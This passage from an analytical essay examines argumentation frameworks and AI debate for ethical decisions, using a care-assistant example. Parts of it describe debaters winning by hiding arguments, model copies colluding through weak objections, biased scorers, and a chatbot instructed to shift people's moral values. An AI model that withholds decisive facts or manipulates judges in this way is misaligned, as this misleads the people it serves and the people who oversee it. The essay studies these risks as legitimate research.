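A lean can also make up for an omission. If the model read about the refusal in the Jones mother's notes and therefore started at 0.3, the assistant would rightly keep quiet even though the generator had left R out of the graph. But a model that simply prefers silence would start at 0.3 for the Smiths too, and the assistant would wrongly keep quiet. The 0.3 alone isn't enough to tell which kind of model produced it.

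A neutral starting score blocks only this route, since the model can still favour a side when it writes and scores the arguments. It is also a moral choice, because it requires no stronger case for breaking a confidence than for keeping one. A hospital that disagreed could set the starting score for any disclosure at 0.3, so that the support would have to exceed the attack by about 0.29 before the assistant told anyone. The hospital would then decide how strong the case for disclosure must be, instead of leaving this to the model's lean. None of these experiments tested a starting score chosen by people for moral reasons.

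### When the procedure accepts everything

Systems that accept or reject arguments have no starting score, but a lean can still affect them. Qlt-Arg, Han and colleagues' fact-checking method, draws an attack between two passages only if a model labels them contradictory and rates one as more credible. Many questions had no such pair, so the grounded extension usually accepted all ten passages.

Marking the accepted passages for the final model had mixed effects on accuracy. On a dataset of conflicting web pages, a model given ten passages was right 78.2% of the time. Adding the marks alone lowered this to 76.7%, while adding both the marks and the credibility scores raised it to 80.3%.

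When the extension does reject a passage, the credibility scores determine which one, because every attack runs from the more credible passage to the less credible one. Suppose a designer used the same method for the care assistant, and a model judged that the health argument, H, and the refusal, R, contradict each other. If the model rated H at 0.71 and R at 0.70, H would attack R and nothing would attack H. The program would then accept H and reject R because of a difference of 0.01 in the model's ratings.

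### What readers do with the verdict

A person who reads the verdict and its arguments might notice a mistake, but explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience first made their own choice and then saw a suggestion with a written explanation. When they disagreed with the suggestion, they switched to it 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong.

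Seeing arguments for and against an answer may help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. They also accepted more of the right answers with both sides than with no explanation, 67.7% compared with 60.4%. But each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so the differences could be due to chance. People rated the one-sided explanation helpful more often than the two-sided one.

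In the closest test of an argument graph as a display, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 204 people either a map of supporting and opposing reasons or the same content as organised text. On verbal logic puzzles, the map reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 14 percentage points, and by 20 points on the hard puzzles. On visual puzzles, the map made people worse at judging when to trust the AI. On both kinds of puzzle, people gave higher ratings to the format they did worse with.

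This result supports showing the care assistant's arguments as a graph, since they are verbal. But a logic puzzle states all its conditions in the question, so a reader can check the graph against the question and notice a missing condition. The nurse can do the same only if she also reads the mother's notes, and a fluent explanation may discourage her from reading them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people did a fact-checking task. They used the underlying documents less often when they also had a written explanation, although they went back to the documents when the explanation seemed flawed.

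In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer presentations of AI advice made people follow it more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. People rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes, so simply encouraging readers to overrule a system more often is no remedy either.

In moral cases, the recommendation may matter more than the reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people read advice from ChatGPT and then judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. Such influence can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements on some of the scenarios.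 Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later.

### Evidence without a recommendation

One response is to leave out the verdict. Tim Miller proposed this under the name "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to the three most likely. The doctor chooses which to examine, sees evidence for and against each one, and makes the diagnosis. Freedman and colleagues cite Miller's paper as an inspiration for ArgLLMs, which also give arguments on both sides but then add a verdict.

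Tests of the proposal have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people using the proposed approach made more accurate decisions and followed less wrong advice than people given recommendations, but also rejected slightly more good advice. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people to estimate the chance that a person earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against had the largest average error of the five groups, although the differences were not statistically significant. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round.

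In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a theme was present in a set of words. Accuracy was similar with and without an AI recommendation, but people who received one required less evidence to say the theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI help, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. In the care case, a nurse who sees "tell the daughter" might likewise accept a weaker argument for telling her.

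A recommendation may also stop the nurse from leaving the question open. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. For the nurse, suspending judgement could mean asking the mother again before deciding.

Leaving out the verdict removes the starting score and the threshold, but the nurse still depends on the generator for the arguments. She also has to decide how much health and privacy matter. Miller compares his approach with four others and concludes that none of the five helps determine what the people affected value. His approach also requires someone to make the decision, so an assistant that must act alone can't use it.

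### The value of a faithful record

Defenders of formal argumentation value arguments that people can check, as well as accuracy. Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, point out that we can't observe one another's neural processes, and that society works by evaluating checkable arguments. They want AI systems to meet the same standard. Their program turns a model's text into a graph, where known facts can attack arguments that contradict them. Freedman and colleagues similarly say that accuracy scores don't capture the most important benefits of ArgLLMs, which are faithful explanations that users can contest.

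This is a good reason to keep the graph even if it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. Suppose Mrs Jones complains that the assistant told her daughter. An investigator who knows about the refusal can check whether it was in the graph and recompute the verdict with the refusal included.

People may still be reluctant to rely on such a record. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical users rated the explanations moderately well but were reluctant to use them to explain their decisions to colleagues. The users lacked information about how reliable the explanations were and how certain the predictions were.

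The record is also less informative when the model supplies the starting score. If the root starts at 0.7 and the full care graph lowers it to 0.55, the arguments explain the fall of 0.15 but not the 0.7, which is the reason the assistant tells the daughter. With a starting score of 0.5, the whole verdict can be traced to the arguments and the designer's rule. Starting there also lowered accuracy in both sets of experiments, but its effect on ethical verdicts is unknown.

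## Can an opposing model supply the missing side?

A missing argument can enter the graph only if a person or a model writes it. A generator that omitted Mrs Jones's refusal may omit it again if the program just prompts it for more arguments. In *adversarial generation*, one model, or one copy of a model, argues against what another has produced. A model prompted for reasons to reject "tell the daughter" might use details in the mother's notes that a model prompted for both sides left out.

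### Advocates, critics and questioners

One way to supply the missing side is to assign opposite answers to two advocates. The program gives the mother's notes to both, then tells one to argue for telling the daughter and the other to argue for keeping quiet. Each writes its case, reads the other's, and replies, for a fixed number of rounds. In most experiments a person or a model then picks a winner. An argumentation system would instead turn each point into a node, draw an attack arrow for each rebuttal, and compute the verdict.

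A critic starts after the generator has finished. It reads the graph and the notes and looks for an objection to the verdict, such as the refusal missing from the Jones graph. The program can then run a defender to answer the objection, and continue the exchange until neither model adds anything.

*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* studies a game with this structure. Two players take turns adding arguments to a common pool, and a player whose turn doesn't produce the outcome they want loses. This rule suits the problem of omission because each player has to search for considerations that change the verdict.

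A questioner asks questions about an argument instead of arguing for a side. It draws them from *argumentation schemes*, common patterns of everyday argument that the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* about where arguments of that kind tend to fail. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents' decisions, puts the number of schemes at about sixty.

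Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate the practical reasoning scheme, which recommends an action as a means to a goal. Their example is the argument that the minimum wage should be raised because this would make the economy fairer. The critical questions are whether other goals conflict with this one, whether another action would achieve it more efficiently, what consequences the action might have, and whether it is practically possible.

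The care assistant's health argument, H, follows the same pattern, with the mother's health as the goal and telling the daughter as the means. The question about alternatives might prompt a model to suggest asking the mother again. The question about conflicting goals is relevant to the refusal but doesn't include it, so the model answering still has to find it in the notes.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri produced questions for political debates in two ways. When people filled in Walton's templates, the questions were mostly about how the premises relate to one another, and about 39% needed editing. When two language models wrote questions directly, more of the questions were about evidence and the meaning of terms, but many were irrelevant or not critical. The researchers concluded that the methods complement each other. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) later provided about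 5,000 annotated questions and tested eleven models on the task.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on this task. In one prompt, a model received the schemes found in a text, with their question templates, and had to generate critical questions. In another, a model had to act as a strict, sceptical judge and choose the best three. In a decision system, this selection could introduce another omission by leaving out the question about conflicting goals.

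*TRACE* also computes a score by dividing the number of questions answered by the number that apply. If four questions apply to H and the system answers three, the score is 0.75. A reader can then see which line of inquiry is still open, which a finished graph does not show. But a high score doesn't mean the model has found every relevant consideration. A model that missed the refusal could answer that no other goals conflict with the mother's health, and the question would presumably count as answered.

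### Why rivals should reveal what is missing

Economists have studied whether a decision-maker can rely on information from interested parties. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises an optimistic answer from Milgrom and Roberts (1986). If the parties' statements are verifiable and, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, then the only equilibrium is full revelation. In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

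To see why, suppose that in the care case both advocates know about the refusal, nobody has mentioned it, and the program is about to tell the daughter. The advocate for not telling her would do better by pointing to the note that records the refusal, so silence about the refusal isn't an equilibrium. This holds even if the other advocate isn't honest or even-handed, as long as some party knows the fact, gains from revealing it, and can prove it.

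Rivals may still withhold information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies that can each publish test results only for their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well.

| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes |
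|---|---|---|
| Company publishes nothing | 25% of customers | 40% |
| Company publishes | 20% | 34% |

A company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent. Yet each would sell to 34% of customers if both published. If the companies could also publish results about each other's drugs, each would gain by exposing its rival's results, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. The equivalent in a debate between models is to give each advocate all the notes and let it attack the other's case as well as defend its own.

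Gentzkow and Kamenica's model also assumes that no party can drown out another with useless messages, as if the receiver processed everything correctly and without effort. DF-QuAD doesn't meet this assumption, since two paraphrases of H were enough to reverse the care assistant's verdict. Gentzkow and Kamenica add that competition can fail when parties speak in turn, because a party may withhold a fact that helps it if disclosing it would provoke others to reveal something worse.

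### When it pays to hide an argument

An advocate can also win by leaving out part of what it knows. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) analyses when a party that wants one particular argument, its *focal argument*, in the grounded extension does best by presenting everything it has.

Their main example is a chain of four arguments in which each attacks the next. The care case can take the same form:

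- W: the mother put the same refusal in writing months ago, when she was well.
- L: she was delirious when she refused last week. W attacks L.
- R: she refused last week. L attacks R.
- H: telling the daughter protects her health. R attacks H.

Suppose the advocate for telling knows W, L and H, while its opponent knows only R. If the advocate presents everything, the program accepts W because nothing attacks it, rejects L, accepts R and rejects H. If the advocate leaves out W, nothing attacks L, so the program accepts L, rejects R and accepts H, and the advocate wins without presenting anything false.

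Rahwan and colleagues prove that a party never gains by hiding arguments if none of its arguments attacks its own focal argument, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. W violates this condition because a chain of three attacks leads from W to H. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the advocate for telling also had an unanswered objection to R, it could reveal W and still win.

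When parties can invent arguments as well as hide them, honesty is safe only under the further condition that no argument outside a party's own set defends its focal argument, directly or indirectly. Ethical disputes will rarely meet this condition, because a party can nearly always think of some fact that would help its case if it were true. "She told me yesterday that she had changed her mind" would help the advocate for telling in almost any version of the story.

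Hiding the written refusal (W) works only because the opponent doesn't know about it. An opponent that had read it would have a strong reason to mention it, as Milgrom and Roberts's result requires.

### Two copies of one model

An opposing copy of a model can have the same notes as the generator, so it could supply considerations that the generator had available but didn't write down. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that there are many of these, since models' lists contained points that their essays left out. But assigning the copies opposite sides won't produce a consideration that the model wouldn't generate when arguing for either side. When Kim and colleagues asked single models for essays as varied as possible, each model's essays still left out about half of the main arguments that humans made.

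Shin (1998), which Gentzkow and Kamenica also cite, analyzes two opposed parties who each have independent evidence. Together, they always give the decision-maker more information than one direct observation would. Two copies of one AI model that read the same notes after the same training lack that independence, so they are closer to one observer reporting twice. Models from different companies may share gaps as well, though perhaps fewer.

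The theory also requires a party that wants the fact known. A model has no stake in whether the daughter finds out, so an instruction has to substitute for that interest. Instructions do change how models debate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found that models told to prioritise convincing their opponents were less likely to change their verdicts or reach agreement. But an instruction may not fully override a model's own leaning, since models tend to win more debates when they defend their own answers.

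An opponent can also look active without opposing much. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* gives an example of collusion in which one player adds a superfluous argument that attacks one of its own later arguments, and so loses a game it could have won. Two copies of a model could produce something similar without a secret agreement. If both favour telling the daughter, the copy assigned to argue for keeping quiet may choose weak objections.

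As a remedy, the paper proposes a rule that players may add only the arguments they need to achieve their aim, and proves that an honest player loses nothing by following it. The proof applies to semantics that accept or reject arguments, but not to DF-QuAD, where surplus arguments can raise a side's strength. The rule would also expose only surplus arguments, so it would not expose an opponent that never mentions the refusal.

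An opposing model can quote the line in the notes that records last week's refusal, and a nurse or a program can check that the line is there. But nobody can look up how much the refusal should count against a risk to the mother's health, so the economic theory gives better grounds for using opposing models to find facts than to weigh values.

### What happens in experiments

The clearest evidence that debate improves people's judgements comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, to judge claims from a set of 121 with known answers. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o defended opposite answers for three rounds. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.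 The models could cite reference sources in both conditions.

People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards, but fell slightly with a single consultant, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. Consultancy changed their answers from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Among people with sceptical views, final accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between debate and consultancy.

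These debates met the theory's conditions unusually well, since both sides had the evidence and could cite it. But the experiment compared them only with an adviser arguing for one side. It did not test a single generator that writes arguments for both sides, which would be the more natural comparison for an argumentation system. Rahman and colleagues also measured people's answers and confidence, not whether the debates contained considerations that a single model would have missed.

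An opposing model may do less to correct one-sidedness than to correct omission. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. Both debaters had the same evidence. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias in the reader. They moved information to anchor the reader's judgement, added logical fallacies or jargon, or lengthened the speeches with an extra supporting reason.

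These changes moved people's choices towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but there was too little data to establish an effect for any single technique. Speaking order mattered more, with people right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The model judge in Carro and colleagues' debates instead favoured the second speaker.

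Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the judgement of at least one of six language models, so the 8.6 points apply to manipulations already known to influence a judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the jargon, which might have reduced the effect.

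Neither experiment involved a moral question, but a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen did. They used 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose posts that commenters disagreed about. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the posts in pairs for up to four rounds. Nobody assigned the models sides, so they argued only when their verdicts differed.

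When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas, while the other two models tested did so in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of dilemmas if Claude answered first, but Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% if GPT-4.1 answered first. Their first verdicts matched in 66% of dilemmas when they answered simultaneously. GPT-4.1 apparently often adopted Claude's verdict where it would otherwise have given a different one, although it rarely changed a verdict it had already stated. A designer who wants independent objections should therefore collect both models' arguments before showing either model the other's.

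Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked the values behind the verdicts. They called a value *inherited* if a model that changed its verdict adopted a value that only its opponent had raised in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty, such as consent and autonomy, from GPT-4.1. Debate can thus pass a consideration from one model to another, but pooling the two models' first answers would have included the same values without any debate. The value labels are also rough. A model assigned them, and their average similarity to a person's labels was only 0.53, where 1 means the same set of values.

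### Facts lost during discussion

Models can drop considerations they started with over a long exchange. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this on 710 ethical cases from the same kind of forum and 1,044 news issues. They split each case into short facts and had GPT-5 mark a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgement. They gave each of several copies of one model some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no answer. After every round of discussion, they checked which facts still appeared in what the copies wrote.

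Before the discussion, a model's copies together stated all the critical facts. On the ethical cases, copies of GPT-4.1 kept 35% to 47% of those facts in the third round, depending on which copies could read which messages. Copies of Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 77% to 78%. On news issues, the copies lost up to about 72% of the critical facts. The copies also moved towards agreement, and Wan and colleagues found that their final positions stayed close to the model's own lean.

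Human checks matched the labels for which facts were critical about 77% of the time. More importantly, a fact counted as lost if nobody repeated it in the latest round, even if it had appeared earlier. An argumentation program can prevent this loss by keeping every round's arguments in the graph. The result is a strong reason not to build the graph from a closing summary. *When Debate Helps* (2026) gives similar evidence from reasoning tasks, where later rounds can improve accuracy but reduce the variety of answers.

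Keeping every round is useful only if later rounds add new arguments. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) examined eight-turn debates on 71 motions in six languages, among models from four companies. A program extracted the arguments from each turn and measured how similar each argument was to the closest earlier one. Similarity increased as the debates went on, partly because there were more earlier arguments to match.

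Lai then added an instruction to introduce at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on a stakeholder or trade-off in each turn, which reduced similarity in all six languages. The similarity measure works better for averages than for individual arguments, and it can't distinguish a useless repetition from a rebuttal that has to restate its target. It can show that an argument is new to the debate, but not that it fills an important gap.

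| Experiment | What it measured | What it can reveal about omission |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People's answers and confidence | Nothing directly |
| Liu and colleagues | People's choices when the evidence was fixed | Nothing directly |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Changes of verdict, and values taken from an opponent | Whether considerations pass between models |
| Wan and colleagues | Critical facts still mentioned after each round | Whether discussion loses considerations |
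| Lai | Similarity of arguments to earlier ones | Whether later turns repeat earlier ones |

None of these experiments compares the coverage of two opposed copies with the coverage of one generator given the same number of requests. Until one does, the claim that opposition brings out missing considerations rests mainly on theory, and that theory only partly applies to two copies of the same model.

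### When the objections are manufactured

A model told to object will do so even when it has found nothing to object to. In the Jones household, a critic that finds the refusal corrects the verdict. In the Smith household, nobody refused and "tell" is already the right verdict, but a critic under the same instructions might write that she would probably refuse if anyone asked. If the scorer gives this objection 0.5, the merged attack rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the root falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the assistant wrongly keeps quiet.

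Requiring both sides to have the same number of arguments makes this worse. Suppose the mother has collapsed and the assistant must decide whether to call an ambulance. Three arguments support calling: she may die without treatment (0.95), the assistant can't treat her (0.6), and her care plan says to call (0.5). Their merged strength is 0.99. With no objections, the root's final strength is 0.995.

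The rule now requires three objections, so the opposing model writes that the woman dislikes hospitals, that she may recover by herself, and that someone else may need the ambulance more.

| Score of each objection | Merged attack | Root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objections | 0 | 0.995 | Call |
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.86 | Call |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.56 | Call |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.499 | Don't call |

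If the objections have a strength of 0.5 each, they make an obvious decision look nearly balanced. They reverse the decision at 0.8 each, which a fluent writer might achieve. DF-QuAD is vulnerable to this because the merged strength of a side's arguments can't exceed 1. Once the better side is close to 1, its further arguments add almost nothing, while each new objection still narrows the gap between the two sides.

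Under the grounded semantics, one manufactured objection can defeat the argument for calling if nobody answers it, or leave the program without a recommendation if the two attack each other. The "N/A" option in the ArgLLM prompts provides some protection against this, but an equal-numbers rule removes that protection.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, human judges with mainstream views moved from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and, by subtraction, from wrong to right in about 15.5%. Debate helped because over a third of their initial answers were wrong. On an easier question, 95% might start out right. If debate misled the same share of initially correct judges, about 13%, accuracy would fall by nearly 13 points, while correcting every initial mistake would gain only 5. People might resist bad arguments better on easy questions, but initial confidence gave little protection in this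 experiment. Of the people who were right and strongly confident, 13.1% still changed to the wrong answer, compared with 11.8% of those who were right but had low confidence.

The obvious defence is to have a scorer give poor objections low scores. If each objection scores 0.1, the root in the ambulance case recovers to 0.86. But the scorer then decides which objections are real, and its bias can affect that decision. A scorer biased towards telling Mrs Jones's daughter might treat the refusal as another forced objection and give it 0.2. The merged attack would be 0.68 against a support of 0.7. The resulting score would be 0.51, so the assistant would still tell her, even though the opposing model had found the decisive consideration.

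Designers can limit the scorer's discretion by making the opponent quote the line in the notes that supports each factual objection. That would remove the invented refusal in the Smith household and keep the real one in the Jones household. It would not settle how much a true but minor fact, such as the mother's dislike of hospitals, should count. For that, designers could test the scorer on cases where people agree about the answer, some with a strong, genuine objection and some with only forced ones. If the scorer gives low scores to both the genuine and the forced objections, it is discounting the opponent regardless of what the opponent argues.

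## Do several models cover more than one?

Using several models reduces omission only if the models leave out different things. Suppose each of five models has a 30% chance of missing the refusal in Mrs Jones's notes. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the models always miss the same things, the chance stays at 30%.

Models probably share some omissions but not all. Suppose all models miss the same fifth of decisive considerations, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. One model then misses 30%, two together miss about 21%, and five together miss about 20%. The second model removes nearly all the omissions that extra models can remove.

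*Argument Collapse* reports a similar result. Pooling five models' essays raised coverage to 73.9%, but the pool recovered far fewer of the arguments that only one person had made.

### Merging argument trees

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends ArgLLMs to several models. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each build a tree of arguments about the same claim. A model may write up to three arguments at each point and chooses which side each one supports. The program then attaches all the trees to a single root. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict. The root's starting score is either 0.5 or GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim.

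Ng and colleagues used the same three collections of claims as Freedman and colleagues. Their most useful baseline builds and scores the three trees in the same way but keeps them separate and takes the majority of their verdicts. The table shows accuracy for trees of depth 1.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models vote without arguments | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
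| Three separate trees vote, neutral start | 68.3% | 66.1% | 56.8% |
| One merged tree, neutral start | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Three separate trees vote, GPT-4o mini's starting score | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| One merged tree, GPT-4o mini's starting score | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

Merging the trees was 1.2 to 3.4 points more accurate than taking a vote among them. Both methods generate arguments in the same way, so the gain comes from how the program combines them. Voting counts a tree that ends at 0.51 the same as one that ends at 0.95, while merging preserves the difference.

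GPT-4o mini's opinion of the claim made a much larger difference, adding about 13 points on average. On medical claims, GPT-4o mini was more accurate alone than with the smaller models' arguments.

None of this shows that the three models covered more considerations than one would have. Ng and colleagues did not count the arguments that only one model wrote, or compare three models with three trees from a single model. When they tested pairs of models, with GPT-4o mini supplying the starting score, adding the third model raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points on TruthfulClaim. On MedClaim, Llama and Phi did as well as all three models, which included Mistral.

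The prompts would also need changing for ethical questions. Llama's and Phi's prompts tell the model to decide whether the claim is likely to be true and then to write mostly arguments for that answer, so the number of arguments on each side depends partly on which answer each model picks. Suppose three models all pick telling the daughter, and each writes two arguments for telling her and one against. If every argument scores 0.5, the support is 0.984, the attack is 0.875, and the root ends at 0.55, so the assistant tells her even though no argument is stronger than any other.

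Giving each model one side to defend has a different problem. If the models differ in ability, the verdict can depend on which model gets which side. This happened when Ng and colleagues compared their method with debate. With Llama and Phi as debaters on TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 82% to 84% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer, but only 59% to 68% when Phi did. A designer should therefore have every model argue both sides.

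### One model in several roles

ARGORA, the discussion system by Jin and colleagues, gets its variety by giving participants different fields of expertise. An organising model lists the question's key elements and assigns the fields. The experts first answer without seeing one another's work, and each distinct answer becomes the root of its own graph. Every expert then argues for or against each answer, the other experts review those arguments, and the expert who made an argument may rebut attacks on it. The organiser scores each argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the system selects the answer with the strongest root.

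In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini played all three experts and the organiser. The baseline was a majority vote among three answers from the same model. The last two columns below compare the graph's choice with the answer that had the highest base score before any arguments were taken into account.

| Benchmark | Better of two majority votes | ARGORA | Errors the graph corrected | Errors it introduced |
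|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 63.8% | 20 | 11 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 82.2% | 81.2% | 14 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82.4% | 88.2% | 8 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 12 | 10 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 | 7 |
| MuSR, object placement | 51.1% | 52.3% | 7 | 11 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 53.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 8 |

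ARGORA beat the majority vote on five of the seven benchmarks, but the graphs contributed little of the gain. They corrected 84 errors and introduced 56, a net improvement of 28 answers out of 2,454. On TruthfulQA, where the gain was largest, choosing the expert answer with the highest base score would already have given 87.4%.

The majority vote was also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0 throughout. Three samples from one model were therefore unlikely to differ, while the experts had different prompts. In a further test with GPT-5 mini and five experts, ARGORA did better than the better majority vote on three benchmarks and worse on two.

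When Jin and colleagues set every base score to 0.5, accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 3.1 points.

ARGORA also compares the graph's verdict with a separate judgement by the organising model, which rates each main answer after reading the answers and a condensed transcript, but not the graph or its scores. If the model's top-rated answer differs from the graph's and its confidence is at least as high, the program looks for a single arrow whose removal would make the graph favour the model's answer. The two verdicts agreed on 94% of questions. Overriding the graph corrected three answers and made one correct answer wrong.

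This kind of agreement offers little protection against omission. The judge is the same model that played the experts, and it reads what they wrote. If no expert mentioned Mrs Jones's refusal, the judge is unlikely to mention it either.

The best evidence that roles can uncover new considerations comes from a single case. Jin and colleagues tested models on a generated fake report of a ransomware attack with four planted inconsistencies, such as a criminal website whose address contained the victim's name. Three experts played by Qwen3 14B found all four and called the report fabricated. The same model working alone found none, and so did the much larger GPT-OSS 120B. An ethical system needs this kind of improvement, but the comparison does not show whether asking a single model to list everything suspicious would have worked as well.

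### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

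Choosing models from different companies helped only slightly. Models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore leave fewer gaps in each model's arguments but make the remaining gaps more alike.

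*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. On some of these, all the models chose the same wrong answer.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions. Exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, so people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. Choosing the same wrong answer is also different from leaving out the same point.

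A hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues is closer to the problem of omission. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of them were no doubt poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would put low, but being ranked by 20 firms still helped applicants far less than it would have if the rankings had been independent.

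Shared errors also affect scoring. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated less accurate models because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct. If a generator wrongly writes that the law entitles daughters to see their mothers' medical records, a scorer from another company may share the error and give the argument a high base score.

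### Do models have the same ideas?

Open-ended prompts are a better guide to what models leave out, because the model has to produce the answer itself. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to 100 such prompts. They measured similarity between the responses' embeddings, where 1 means that two of them point in the same direction. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity.

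Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

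Reading the responses gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. This doesn't prove that models vary less than people, because no comparable human responses exist and people have made the same comparison since antiquity. But a designer who wants a different metaphor can't rely on getting one by asking another model.

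Lists helped more than additional models did. The models compared time to 37 things, and 26 of these appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Most of those responses came from five models. This is another reason, when collecting arguments, to ask each model for a list of considerations before adding more models.

### Other models, more samples or different roles

Using different model families has the strongest support of the three, though the evidence is indirect. The gain from pooling in *Argument Collapse* may come partly from having more essays, so a designer should compare a pool of models with the best single model, using the same total number of requests for each.

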